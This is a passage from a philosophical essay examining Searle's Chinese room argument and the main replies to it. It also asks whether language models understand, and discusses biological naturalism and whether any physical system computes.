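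Searle drew a conclusion about each claim made for Schank's programs. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so if he does not understand the Chinese stories, neither does the computer. Since the program can run without any understanding, it cannot fully explain how people understand. He admitted that he had not ruled out that his understanding of English is the same symbol matching on a larger scale, but he found the idea incredible when he compared how he handles the two languages.

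The idea of a person acting as a computer predates Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who follows written steps and need not know how to play chess. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle added a comparison with English. The person in his room understands stories in English, so he knows what understanding a story is like and can report that he does not understand the Chinese ones.

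### From syntax to semantics

In his 1990 *Scientific American* article, Searle set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.

Therefore, programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Searle denies that syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) is either constitutive of semantics (what the symbols mean) or sufficient for it. If syntax were constitutive of semantics, having a meaning would consist in having the right form, as being water consists in being H2O. If it were only sufficient, anything with the right form would also have a meaning, even if having a meaning consisted in something else.

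Searle bases the first premise on what a program is. Machines made of quite different materials can run the same program, and he mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's detailed instructions for building a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. He bases the second premise on the idea that beliefs are defined by their content. Someone who believes that it is raining can express that belief in many different sentences and languages without changing what they believe.

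The room is meant to support the third premise. The man has all of the program's syntax but gets no meaning from it. Searle extends the example to all programs by letting his opponents choose the program. Whatever they choose, he says, a person could follow it without understanding anything.

If the argument is sound, nothing understands solely because it runs a program, however well it behaves. Something that runs a program might still understand for another reason. Searle thought human beings were examples, since one can describe a person as running any number of programs. He also thought a machine could think, because brains are machines, and he did not rule out that an artificial machine could think too.

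The Chinese room argument does not identify anything that suffices for understanding. The abstract of the 1980 paper, in MIT's *John R. Searle, “Minds, brains, and programs”* (2015), makes two separate claims. Searle uses the room to establish that running a program is never enough by itself, but he assumes, as an empirical fact, that features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals. He needs both claims to conclude that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. Someone could accept the room argument and still think that what the program lacks is a body, a history or a different sort of processing.

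Some of Searle's critics predicted that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal processes the mind requires, and would call that artificial intelligence. Searle's only objection was that this makes strong AI trivial by redefining it as whatever artificially produces a mind. He had been arguing against the more precise claim that mental processes are computations over formal symbols.

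Searle's conclusion is also about understanding, while Mara's view is about intelligence, so she could consistently say that the room is intelligent but understands nothing. She would then have to explain how it can reliably answer new questions about a story it does not understand at all. Most of Searle's critics have instead tried to show that the room might understand.

### The systems reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the argument as two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. Defenders of the systems reply, the most common reply, agree that Searle does not understand Chinese but hold that the whole system does. Searle is only one part of that system, like the processor in a computer. The rest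 includes the rulebook, the stores of symbols and the paper on which he works things out.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concluded that if the man does not understand Chinese, the system cannot either, because it is just a part of him.

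The last step does not follow, because a part of a person can do something that the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher Jack Copeland, who points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though many good fielders could not solve them on paper. Similarly, something in the man's head might understand Chinese while he does not. Ned Block and the philosopher David Cole compare the case to multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head.

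Searle had anticipated something like this. He supposes that the man contains two subsystems. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle's opponents think that the subsystem knows more. If someone asked it in Chinese what a hamburger is, it would give a good answer. Searle would say that they are relying on the Turing test, which he disputes, and so are assuming what they need to prove. This is a fair complaint, but he has also assumed that the subsystem knows no more than the man.

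Searle also argued that the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. One can describe a stomach as processing information and running a program, so if input, program and output are enough for understanding, it is hard to see why stomachs do not understand. A defender can answer that the program has to be the right one, and that no stomach answers questions about restaurants. Searle thought that people could interpret what goes into and out of a stomach as information if they liked. But they would need an interpretation on which the stomach gave sensible answers to new questions, and it is far from obvious that they could find one without working out the answers themselves.

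The systems reply shows that Searle cannot infer from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the whole system doesn't understand it. Searle's argument depends on that inference, because what the man can report about himself is the main evidence the thought experiment supplies. The reply does not prove that the system understands, since its defenders have so far offered little evidence beyond the system's good answers.

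### The virtual mind reply

Some critics think that running the program might create a new mind, and that this mind, rather than the man or the whole collection of man, books and paper, would be the one who understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this virtual mind to a character in a video game. One console might run a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console cannot be both clever and stupid, so neither character is identical with it.

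Cole developed the reply by adding questions that Searle had left out. Schank's programs answered questions about what happened in a restaurant, but people in a real conversation might also ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The room would have to answer these too, and its answers would not depend on Searle's own height, breakfast or opinions. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle.

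He then imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. An observer who judged by behaviour would count two minds, and neither could be identical with the man running the program.

Searle's closest answer to the virtual mind reply in 1980 was that subsystems are no better off than the man in the room. Tim Maudlin thought Searle had never adequately answered the reply. The physicist Roger Penrose tried to support Searle by imagining the people of India carrying out the steps of the program. He found it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding that made no difference to anyone's own consciousness. Cole used a thought experiment to argue against this kind of intuition. If each of your neurons were conscious and knew what it was doing,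 your neurons would wrongly find it implausible that their work added up to a person who understands English.

Cole's example is a good reason to distrust what the parts of a system find plausible about the whole, and Penrose's judgement relies on a similar feeling. But the example is no reason to think that the room contains another mind. Cole concludes only that if there is any understanding, it is not Searle's, so a defender of strong AI still has to show that there is some.

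### The robot reply

Others concede that a computer shut in a room could not understand what a hamburger is. People learn what hamburgers are by seeing, making and eating them, or at least by hearing about them and relating the description to things they have seen. These critics therefore propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, and letting it learn as a child does.

Searle pointed out that this gives up the original claim, because if understanding requires the robot's connections to the world, it is not only a matter of manipulating symbols. He also denied that the connections would help. He imagined himself inside the robot, doing the work of its computer. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He follows the rules as before, but he can't see what the camera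 records and has no intention of walking anywhere.

The first answer is right, given how Searle defined strong AI. The second is weaker because it again relies on what the man knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the robot reply with theories on which meaning depends partly on relations to the world. Putnam's account of water is one such theory, and it allows people to refer to H2O without knowing the formula. Similarly, a symbol inside the robot might refer to hamburgers because hamburgers cause it to appear, even if the man who copies it doesn't know what it refers to.

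But a reliable connection to the world is not enough for understanding. The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature but understands nothing about the weather. The robot reply therefore leaves Searle's conclusion about programs intact. It does give his opponents a different theory to work on, that understanding depends on causal contact with the world as well as on the program, and the man's ignorance of Chinese does not refute this theory.

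Searle accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, people who knew nothing more about it would be unable to resist saying it had a mind. He thought they would withdraw that judgement once they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, and would regard it as an ingenious mechanical dummy. Tom would probably react this way. Mara would ask why learning how the robot works should show that it lacks a mind, given that neuroscientists may one day explain her own behaviour in similar detail.

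### The brain simulator reply

Suppose a machine's program reproduces the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker listening to a story and answering questions about it. Someone who denies that the machine understands seems to have no reason left to say that the speaker does.

Searle thought this a strange proposal from supporters of strong AI, since they had claimed that one can study the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changed the room again so that the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned them, the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and it would be absurd to think that the two together do. He argued that the system has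 the same pattern of activity as the brain, but not the brain's ability to produce intentional states.

Neither the pipes nor a brain looks as if it understands anything. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among Searle's predecessors, imagined walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor would see parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. Inside an enlarged brain, a visitor would see neurons releasing chemicals. If failing to see understanding there does not show that brains lack it, failing to see it among the pipes is poor evidence that they lack it.

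Searle can reply that we already know that brains understand, but we don't know that water pipes do. That is true, but it leaves open whether the pipes understand. To show that they don't, he has to say what a brain has besides its pattern of activity, and why understanding requires it. He appeals to the brain's causal powers. To answer the brain simulator reply, he therefore has to rely on his positive view of the mind, which the Chinese room argument was not supposed to require.

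### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. Their article, "Could a Machine Think?", was aimed at the third premise. They constructed a parallel argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
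2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.

Therefore, electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

To support the third premise, a critic of Maxwell imagines a man in a dark room who waves a bar magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that the theory is absurd.

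The critic is mistaken. A man can wave a magnet a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are far too low in frequency and far too weak to see. The critic's third premise seemed obvious only because nobody yet knew what light was, and the dark room made a true theory look ridiculous. The Churchlands thought Searle's third premise was in the same position. People know too little about meaning to rule out in advance that the right sort of symbol processing produces it.

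Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical properties, and physicists can explain how those properties cause everything that light does. Formal symbols as such have no physical properties, he argued, so scientists have nothing to discover about how such symbols might produce a mind. He had made much the same point in 1980, when he wrote that the only causal power of a program's formal properties is to produce the program's next stage when a machine runs it.

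This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a program on a shelf could have a mind, but defenders of strong AI are talking about running programs, whose symbols are physical states that cause other physical states. Searle would say that the voltages in a chip have one set of powers and the water in the pipes another, and that the program requires neither. A functionalist would answer that the chip and the pipes share the pattern in which their states cause one another, and that this pattern is what matters. Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on whether functionalism is true, which is one of the questions Searle wanted the argument to settle.

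The Churchlands' argument shows that the third premise needs more support than a thought experiment in which nothing seems to happen, but not that syntax is enough for meaning. Maxwell's theory won acceptance because it explained things, and nobody has an equally successful account of how symbol processing produces meaning.

### Does the room describe a language model?

People wrote knowledge about restaurants into Schank's programs. A language model learns from text, without anyone writing rules for how to answer a question about hamburgers. During training it repeatedly predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure corrects its errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network.

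Some writers think Searle's argument applies to language models. Mishra (2025), in *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room*, recalls once finding Douglas Hofstadter's optimism about AI compelling, but now suspects that Searle was right and describes language models as Chinese rooms that really exist. The scientist Robert Kurland also defends Searle in *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (2026), published in Catholic World Report. He accepts that a model's rulebook consists of billions of parameters derived from patterns in human text instead of instructions in English, but says it is still only a rulebook, however large it is.

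The American journalist Robert Wright disagrees. In November 2026 he and the political scientist Yascha Mounk discussed whether the room still shows that AI cannot understand. Wright compared training to evolution, because both proceed by trial and error and keep the changes that help. Training is more efficient because it can estimate which changes are likely to help. A model starts with symbols that are gibberish to it, and nobody tells it what the words mean. Yet by the time it can predict them well, its mathematics contains a representation of their meaning.

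In *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in his newsletter Nonzero, Wright argues that a language model has semantics as well as syntax. He illustrates this with a graph that scores animals on how lethal and how fast they are, with the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger because it is more like the scorpion on these two scales. A language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". Searle's manual contained only rules for turning some strings of symbols into others, whereas a model, he says, relates the symbols to meanings between input and output.

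Kurland is right that it does not matter who wrote the rules. A trained model is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, which a man could carry out with a pencil. For a model with ten billion weights, he would need roughly twenty billion steps to produce each fragment of a word, which would take more than six hundred years at one step a second. He would still not know any Chinese at the end, and he could not work out from the numbers which of them stood for tigers. A man with a few rulebooks differs from a language model about as much as the waved magnet differs from a lamp, but Searle intended his argument to hold at any size and speed.

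Wright's map is more useful as a contribution to the systems reply. Searle had challenged his critics to give a reason for attributing understanding to the system other than its good answers, and in 1980 they had little to offer. The map is such a reason, because researchers can look for it inside a model. The man's failure to recognise it is irrelevant, just as his failure to understand Chinese was irrelevant to whether the whole system understood it. Wright defines understanding as the use of information-processing structures functionally comparable to those critical to understanding in the human brain, and he thinks language models have some of them. He is an awkward ally for Mara because he argues from what is inside the program.

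Wright's definition also deliberately leaves out consciousness. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, he said that consciousness should not be the criterion for whether AI can understand, after explaining that it is private and nobody can test for it. A follower of Searle could fairly object that Wright has made the question easier to investigate by changing it. But the 1980 argument was about meaning and did not use consciousness as a premise, so Wright is at least answering Searle's original argument.

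It is less clear that the map amounts to meaning, because it relates words only to other words. A model could place "apple" close to "banana" without connecting either word to actual fruit. Nonzero takes up this objection and points to models that also process images. If someone points a phone at an apple and asks what it is, such a model can name it and suggest a dessert. This is a version of the robot reply in which the system has a camera but cannot move. Searle's answer to the robot reply applies here too, since the picture would reach the man in the room as more numbers. However, that answer showed only that the man would not know what the numbers were about.

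Wright's comparison with evolution may support his case more than he claims. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, hold that an inner state has its meaning partly because of what selection shaped it to do, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood because that is why hearts survived. If they are right, and if training is enough like selection, a model's weights could have acquired meanings from their history. Identical weights produced by accident would have none. Searle could accept all of this and keep his third premise, because the model's understanding would depend on how it came to have its program as well as on the program's syntax.

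## The causal powers of the brain

Searle held that a brain can produce a mind but that a set of water pipes running the same program cannot. According to his account of how brains do this, which he called biological naturalism, processes in the brain cause every mental state, and mental states are themselves features of the brain at a higher level than single neurons. He compared them to the liquidity of water, which is caused by the behaviour of its molecules, although no single molecule is liquid and the liquidity is not something additional to the water.

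Some critics suspected Searle of dualism, the view that the mind is distinct from the physical world. Searle made the same charge against them. A program is independent of whatever runs it, so the same program could in principle run on an electronic machine or in an immaterial soul. He argued that anyone who hopes to create a mind just by writing a program must think the mind is equally independent of the brain. To his surprise, his suggestion that human minds might depend on the physics and chemistry of human brains shocked many AI researchers.

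Searle's charge of dualism seems unfair to most functionalists. A novel can exist on paper, on a screen or in someone's memory, but it has to exist in something, and believing this does not make anyone a dualist about novels. Functionalists can say the same about minds. They do disagree with Searle about whether the material matters, but he needs a separate argument to show that it does.

### From brains to anything else that thinks

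Searle assumes that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality. He infers that anything else able to produce it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a "trivial consequence" of the assumption.

The claim that anything that produces a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's is trivial only if "equal" means equal in the power to produce minds. A helicopter hovering beside a goose must have at least the goose's power to stay in the air, which means enough lift to support its own weight. It does not need feathers, and this requirement does not explain how geese fly. In the same way, anything that produces a mind can do what brains do when they produce minds, but this does not rule out any particular system until someone discovers which features of the brain are responsible.

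Searle did not think there had to be a single way to produce a mind, so SIUE's notes on him overstate his conclusion when they give it as a requirement to duplicate the "specific causal powers" of the brain. He allowed that Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff. He thought this was a question for experiment, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. Similarly, he held that a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like a human one would think, and that a machine built on other chemical principles might think too.

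Elsewhere in the same paper, Searle was less cautious and denied that water pipes, wind, toilet paper or stones could have intentionality, because they are "the wrong kind of stuff". His inference about causal powers does not support this claim, because it leaves open which powers matter. Nor does the Chinese room, which shows at most that running a program would not give pipes a mind. Most people would agree with him about toilet paper, but if experiments are needed to find out whether the Martians' chemistry can produce a mind, they should be needed for water pipes too.

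The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained in 1980 that Searle had given no reason to think biochemistry matters. Fodor argued that it is easy to see how a causal connection with a tree could help to make a thought about that tree, but much harder to see how being made of hydrocarbons could. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the material itself supplies the meaning. However, Fodor also needs more than causal connection, because a tree's shadow is causally connected with the tree and has no thoughts about it.

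Until the causal powers needed for a mind are known, people have to judge by similarity to human beings. Searle says that people attribute mental states to dogs for two reasons. They cannot make sense of a dog's behaviour otherwise, and they can see that a dog is made of much the same stuff as they are, with eyes, a nose and skin. They therefore assume that its behaviour has similar causes. This reasoning is sensible for dogs, but the second reason is missing for a silicon machine, which weakens the case that the machine has a mind without being evidence that it lacks one.

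### Simulation and duplication

An artificial heart duplicates what a heart does because it pumps blood, even though it contains no muscle. A computer model of a heart might predict the pressure in every chamber more accurately than any doctor could, but it would not pump blood. Searle thought that people who expect a program to understand have confused simulation with duplication. He wrote that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet, or a computer model of lactation to produce milk.

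The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) makes the same point with a furnace in *The causal topography of cognition*. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace, but the simulation does not heat the room. Harnad thinks cognition, like heating, is a physical process and not a computation.

These examples show that a simulation often lacks the effects of the real thing, but some simulations do have them. If a program accurately simulates a clerk adding a column of figures, it produces the correct total, so simulating addition seems to involve actually adding. Similarly, a program that simulates a chess player plays chess, and one that simulates a mathematician well enough produces proofs that mathematicians can use.

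Searle (1990) gives a further example while arguing for something else. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of an address to the American Philosophical Association, he remarks that he is typing on a machine that simulates a mechanical typewriter, and that nobody concludes from this that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He is right that a simulation need not explain the thing it simulates, but he was still able to write his address on the simulated typewriter.

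In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, David Chalmers (2012) sorts these cases by whether carrying out the right computation is enough for the process to occur. Every physical system, including a stomach, carries out some computation. But a desktop computer could carry out the stomach's computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. Addition passes this test, because anything that carries out the right computation adds. Chalmers thinks minds pass it too. He calls mentality an organisational invariant, meaning that it stays the same whenever the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts stays the same. The test does not establish this, and he admits that the claim is controversial.

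Searle would qualify even the case of addition. He grants that his desk adding machine can calculate, but says it has no intentionality. A computer asked for two plus two will print "4" without any idea that the symbol means four. A person doing long division, by contrast, consciously follows the rules, and this explains what the person writes down. So whether simulated addition is real addition depends on whether adding requires knowing what the numerals stand for, or only producing the right answer from them.

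Searle's opponents had a better reason for treating minds as a special case. Brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms do not, so a computer might reproduce a mind although it cannot reproduce a fire. Searle replied that if processing information includes understanding it, as when someone reads a story, then computers do not process information. If it does not, then thermostats and hurricanes process information too, and the resemblance between brains and computers gives no reason to think a computer could have a mind. The second half of this reply is too hasty, because a chess program and a human player may both consider the same sequence of moves and reject it for the same reason, while a hurricane does nothing comparable.

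Thinking may well include both kinds of thing. Finding the shortest route home is like addition, because a system that reliably finds it has done everything the task requires. Pain looks more like milk. A program that listed all the causes and effects of a toothache would not obviously produce pain, and a philosopher who thinks a sufficiently detailed program would do so has to argue for it. Both sides connect intelligence with solving problems, which puts it closer to addition, so Searle's examples do little to undermine Mara's view that the program is intelligent. Mara was talking about an ability to deal with new problems. A photocopier also delivers correct proofs, but only those that someone puts into it, so Tom could not use it as a counterexample.

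### Does a wall run a word processor?

Functionalists assume that there is a plain fact about which computations a thing carries out. Searle denied this in his 1990 address. He had meant the Chinese room to show that syntax does not guarantee meaning. He now argued that physics does not determine syntax, and he regretted not having seen this ten years earlier.

Alan Turing defined a computing machine as one that rewrites 0s and 1s according to a set of instructions. A real computer contains no actual 0s or 1s, only voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s. By Turing's definition, a computer only needs states that someone can label this way, so it could be made from many other things. Writers have suggested cogs, water, trained pigeons, and an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese. Engineers can also make carburettors from different materials, such as brass or steel, but not from pigeons, because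 a carburettor has to have a certain physical effect.

Searle concluded that on this definition everything is a computer. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, then a popular word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was also running any program that a brain runs.

Hilary Putnam had worked out a similar argument in more detail two years earlier. Chalmers (1996) sets it out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* An automaton is an abstract machine with a list of possible states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example alternates between state A and state B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so one can divide the period into seven distinct one-minute stages, s₁ to s₇. If s₁, s₃, s₅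 and s₇ are labelled state A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ are labelled state B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the rules require. A different labelling would match the rock to a different automaton, so if running the right program were enough for a mind, the rock would have one.

Chalmers replies that a program is more than a record of what happened, because it also determines what would have happened otherwise. WordStar moves the text along when someone inserts a letter, and it would have deleted a letter if the person had pressed a different key. To run a program, a physical system must have a causal structure that mirrors all the program's rules, including those that aren't used on a particular occasion. The rock fails in two ways. Even the transitions it made were not reliable, because slightly different weather could have put it in a different condition at 12:03. And if the automaton also had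 rules about states C and D, nothing in the rock would correspond to them.

These counterfactual conditions are very demanding. Suppose that a program's state has two parts, each with two possible values. The program then has four possible states and four rules, each of which picks one of the four states as the next. Transitions chosen at random would have a one in 4⁴, or 256, chance of matching all four rules. Chalmers considers a program with a thousand parts and ten possible values for each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states and at least as many rules, so the chance that an arbitrary set of transitions would obey them all is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He sees no reason to think that Searle's wall meets these conditions.

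Chalmers concedes that some objects run every automaton that takes no input. He proves this for any object that contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Most physical objects probably qualify, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial. He responds that an automaton without input is like a wind-up toy and could never describe a mind.

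Allowing input does not fully solve the problem. With a dial and a memory of everything it has received, a machine that always prints 0 would count as running a program that tests for prime numbers and then prints 0 whatever the result. Chalmers therefore requires the system's state to have many parts in different places, which affect one another as the program specifies. Curtis Brown objects that these richer automata also have trivial implementations when they are finite and take no input. His objection is a problem for anyone who wants an exact definition of running a program, but it gives much less support to the claim that the wall runs WordStar, because WordStar and people both take input.

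Another response is to question whether the counterfactual conditions matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop argues that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. He thinks this is enough to show that no functional account can explain feelings or visual experiences. Tim Maudlin had raised a related puzzle in 1989. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is currently inactive. The system would now respond differently to some input it never receives. It is hard to believe that this changes what the system is experiencing.

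The puzzle is serious for functionalists about consciousness, but it does not threaten the capabilities view of intelligence. An ability is largely a matter of what a system would do in different circumstances. A recording of a brilliant conversation is not itself intelligent, because it would continue in the same way whatever anyone said to it. Chalmers makes a similar point about a videotape of his own life.

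### Who decides what a machine computes

Searle expected a reply like Chalmers's. He thought a tighter definition of computation, one that took account of the causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but that this would not help. The philosopher John Preston therefore separates the argument about the wall from a second one, which Searle considered more fundamental. According to the second argument, computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only because someone uses or interprets it that way.

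Searle compares computers to chairs. A rock shaped exactly like a chair would not function as one until someone sat on it or thought of it as a seat, whereas hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise whatever anyone thinks about them. A laptop has a user who interprets what happens on the screen, and Searle asks who the user would be if the brain were a computer.

*From Maps to Metabolism*, by Mark Bishop and S. J. Nasuto, uses an example from Spencer and colleagues. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts.

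| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

A logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, computes AND if 5 volts means "true". The same gate computes OR if 0 volts means "true", and nothing inside it makes either reading more correct.

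On both readings, though, the gate's output is at 5 volts when both inputs are, and at 0 volts otherwise. This is as much a fact about the gate as pumping is a fact about hearts, and only the names "true" and "false" depend on an observer. Chalmers accepts that one object can run many programs at once and that people's interests affect which of them they care about, but he thinks that whether an object runs a given program is an objective question.

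Searle agrees that such patterns exist and that scientists could find them in a brain. He objects to calling them computations, and he argues that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in. A functionalist, who thinks that the pattern of causes and effects is what matters, could give up the word "computation". The pattern exists whether or not anyone interprets it, so the question about the brain's user would no longer arise. Searle would then need a reason other than the argument from observers to think that the pattern is not enough.

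The argument is more successful when it concerns meaning. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program whose output controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each lamp showing the value of the piece on one square. The program is unchanged, but nobody is playing chess. The meaning of the symbols seems to depend on how people use them, as Searle said in 1980. If so, a program cannot understand anything just by being the program it is.

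### Is Searle an essentialist?

Searle's view of the mind is essentialist in form. On his account, two systems can give the same answers in Chinese although only one understands the language, and the difference between them is physical. He also insists that the difference between things with minds and things without them must be intrinsic. Otherwise, he says, anyone could choose to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them.

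John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this must be false. Putnam's account of water also starts from clear samples, and on that account no one could discover that the samples were not water.

Searle can be called an essentialist even though he thought that artefacts could have minds. Essentialists about water accept that a chemist can make it by burning hydrogen, and that the result is as much water as rain is. Searle's essentialism is also compatible with his leaving it to neuroscientists to identify the powers, just as English speakers in 1700 left the nature of water to future chemists.

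The Martians are harder to accommodate. They could have minds even with a different chemistry, whereas the liquid on Twin Earth is not water, because its microstructure is different. Searle's essence must therefore be a power that different chemical structures could share, not a chemical structure itself, and so far it is described only as the power to produce minds. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. That explanation isn't false, but a chemist could give a more informative one. Searle's essence is also a placeholder for now, though he does suggest looking for the real one in the physical workings of the brain.

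Searle's essentialism is also about minds. He writes that a system could have human capacities in some area without any intentionality, as his adding machine does. A defender of the capabilities view could agree and call those capacities intelligence. Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence", only one of which requires a mind. "Biophysical essentialism" is therefore a good label for his theory of mind, but it describes a theory of intelligence only in the sense that requires a mind.

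### Later versions of the view

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth has adopted the name biological naturalism for the claim that consciousness might depend on being a living organism. This is more specific than Searle's thesis because it suggests that the relevant causal powers have something to do with life. Seth holds the view tentatively. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

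In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in the magazine UnHerd that he had talked at length with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that the subtlety and intelligence of its conversation had persuaded him it was conscious. According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, Seth replied that Dawkins was conflating intelligence with consciousness. Fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of experience, because AI systems can produce it by mechanisms that do not involve experience. Mara could accept both of these points.

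The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner reached a similar conclusion in 2026, with reasoning closer to Searle's argument about observers. Lerchner uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as a physical process. As Bishop and Nasuto present his account, physical processes are continuous, and there is no computation until someone, whom he calls a mapmaker, divides them into separate states. He concludes that a program can simulate consciousness but cannot produce it. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system with the right physical dynamics might be conscious, even if it were not alive.

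Lerchner also argues that putting the computer in a robot would leave its program as cut off from the world as the man in the Chinese room. Sensors turn light or heat into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and motors turn the program's results into movement, so the program itself only ever deals with numbers. This can't fully explain why the robot would lack experiences, because a brain is cut off in much the same way. No light gets past the retina, and everything further in works on nerve impulses. Based on his account, Lerchner could reply that an engineer calibrates the robot's converter while nobody calibrates an eye. But it is not obvious why calibration by an engineer should prevent a system from having experiences.

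In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto argue that Searle had anticipated the main points of Lerchner's argument. They also try to say what physical dynamics consciousness requires. A living cell constantly makes and repairs its own parts, and dies if it stops. Bishop and Nasuto think that this gives an organism a stake in what happens to it, and that consciousness depends on having that stake. An ordinary robot has none, because people build and maintain it.

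Bishop and Nasuto support their proposal with an experiment in which Nasuto and his colleagues grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a small mobile robot. The living neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough without the self-maintaining body it normally belongs to. The result counts against the idea that neurons alone are enough for understanding. It is weak evidence for their proposal, though, because a small culture of neurons lacks most of a rat's brain as well as its body.

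Bishop and Nasuto's criterion is also difficult to apply. They say that a system instantiates a process only if it is that very physical process. A weather model does not instantiate a storm, for example, because it contains no moving air or moisture. Taken strictly, this would rule out consciousness in Searle's Martians, whose brains run on a different chemistry, and in any artificial system. Yet Bishop and Nasuto want to leave artificial consciousness possible, so they have to describe the process abstractly enough for different materials to share it. A functionalist will then ask why that description can leave out the chemistry but not the metabolism.

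Bishop and Nasuto's paper, like Lerchner's argument, is about consciousness, but it often moves from consciousness to understanding. They describe a robot without metabolism as having real behaviour but no understanding, and they use the Chinese room as an argument about experience. Those steps require the premise that nothing understands unless it is conscious. They do not argue separately that such a robot could not be intelligent, and they describe it as capable of sophisticated behaviour.

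## The right process inside

Searle thought that the physical powers of brains separate a mind from an imitation, while Ned Block thought the difference lay in how a system processes information, whatever it is made of. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they produced their behaviour differently. He called this doctrine psychologism, though "the process view" is a plainer name. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

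### Aunt Bertha's machine

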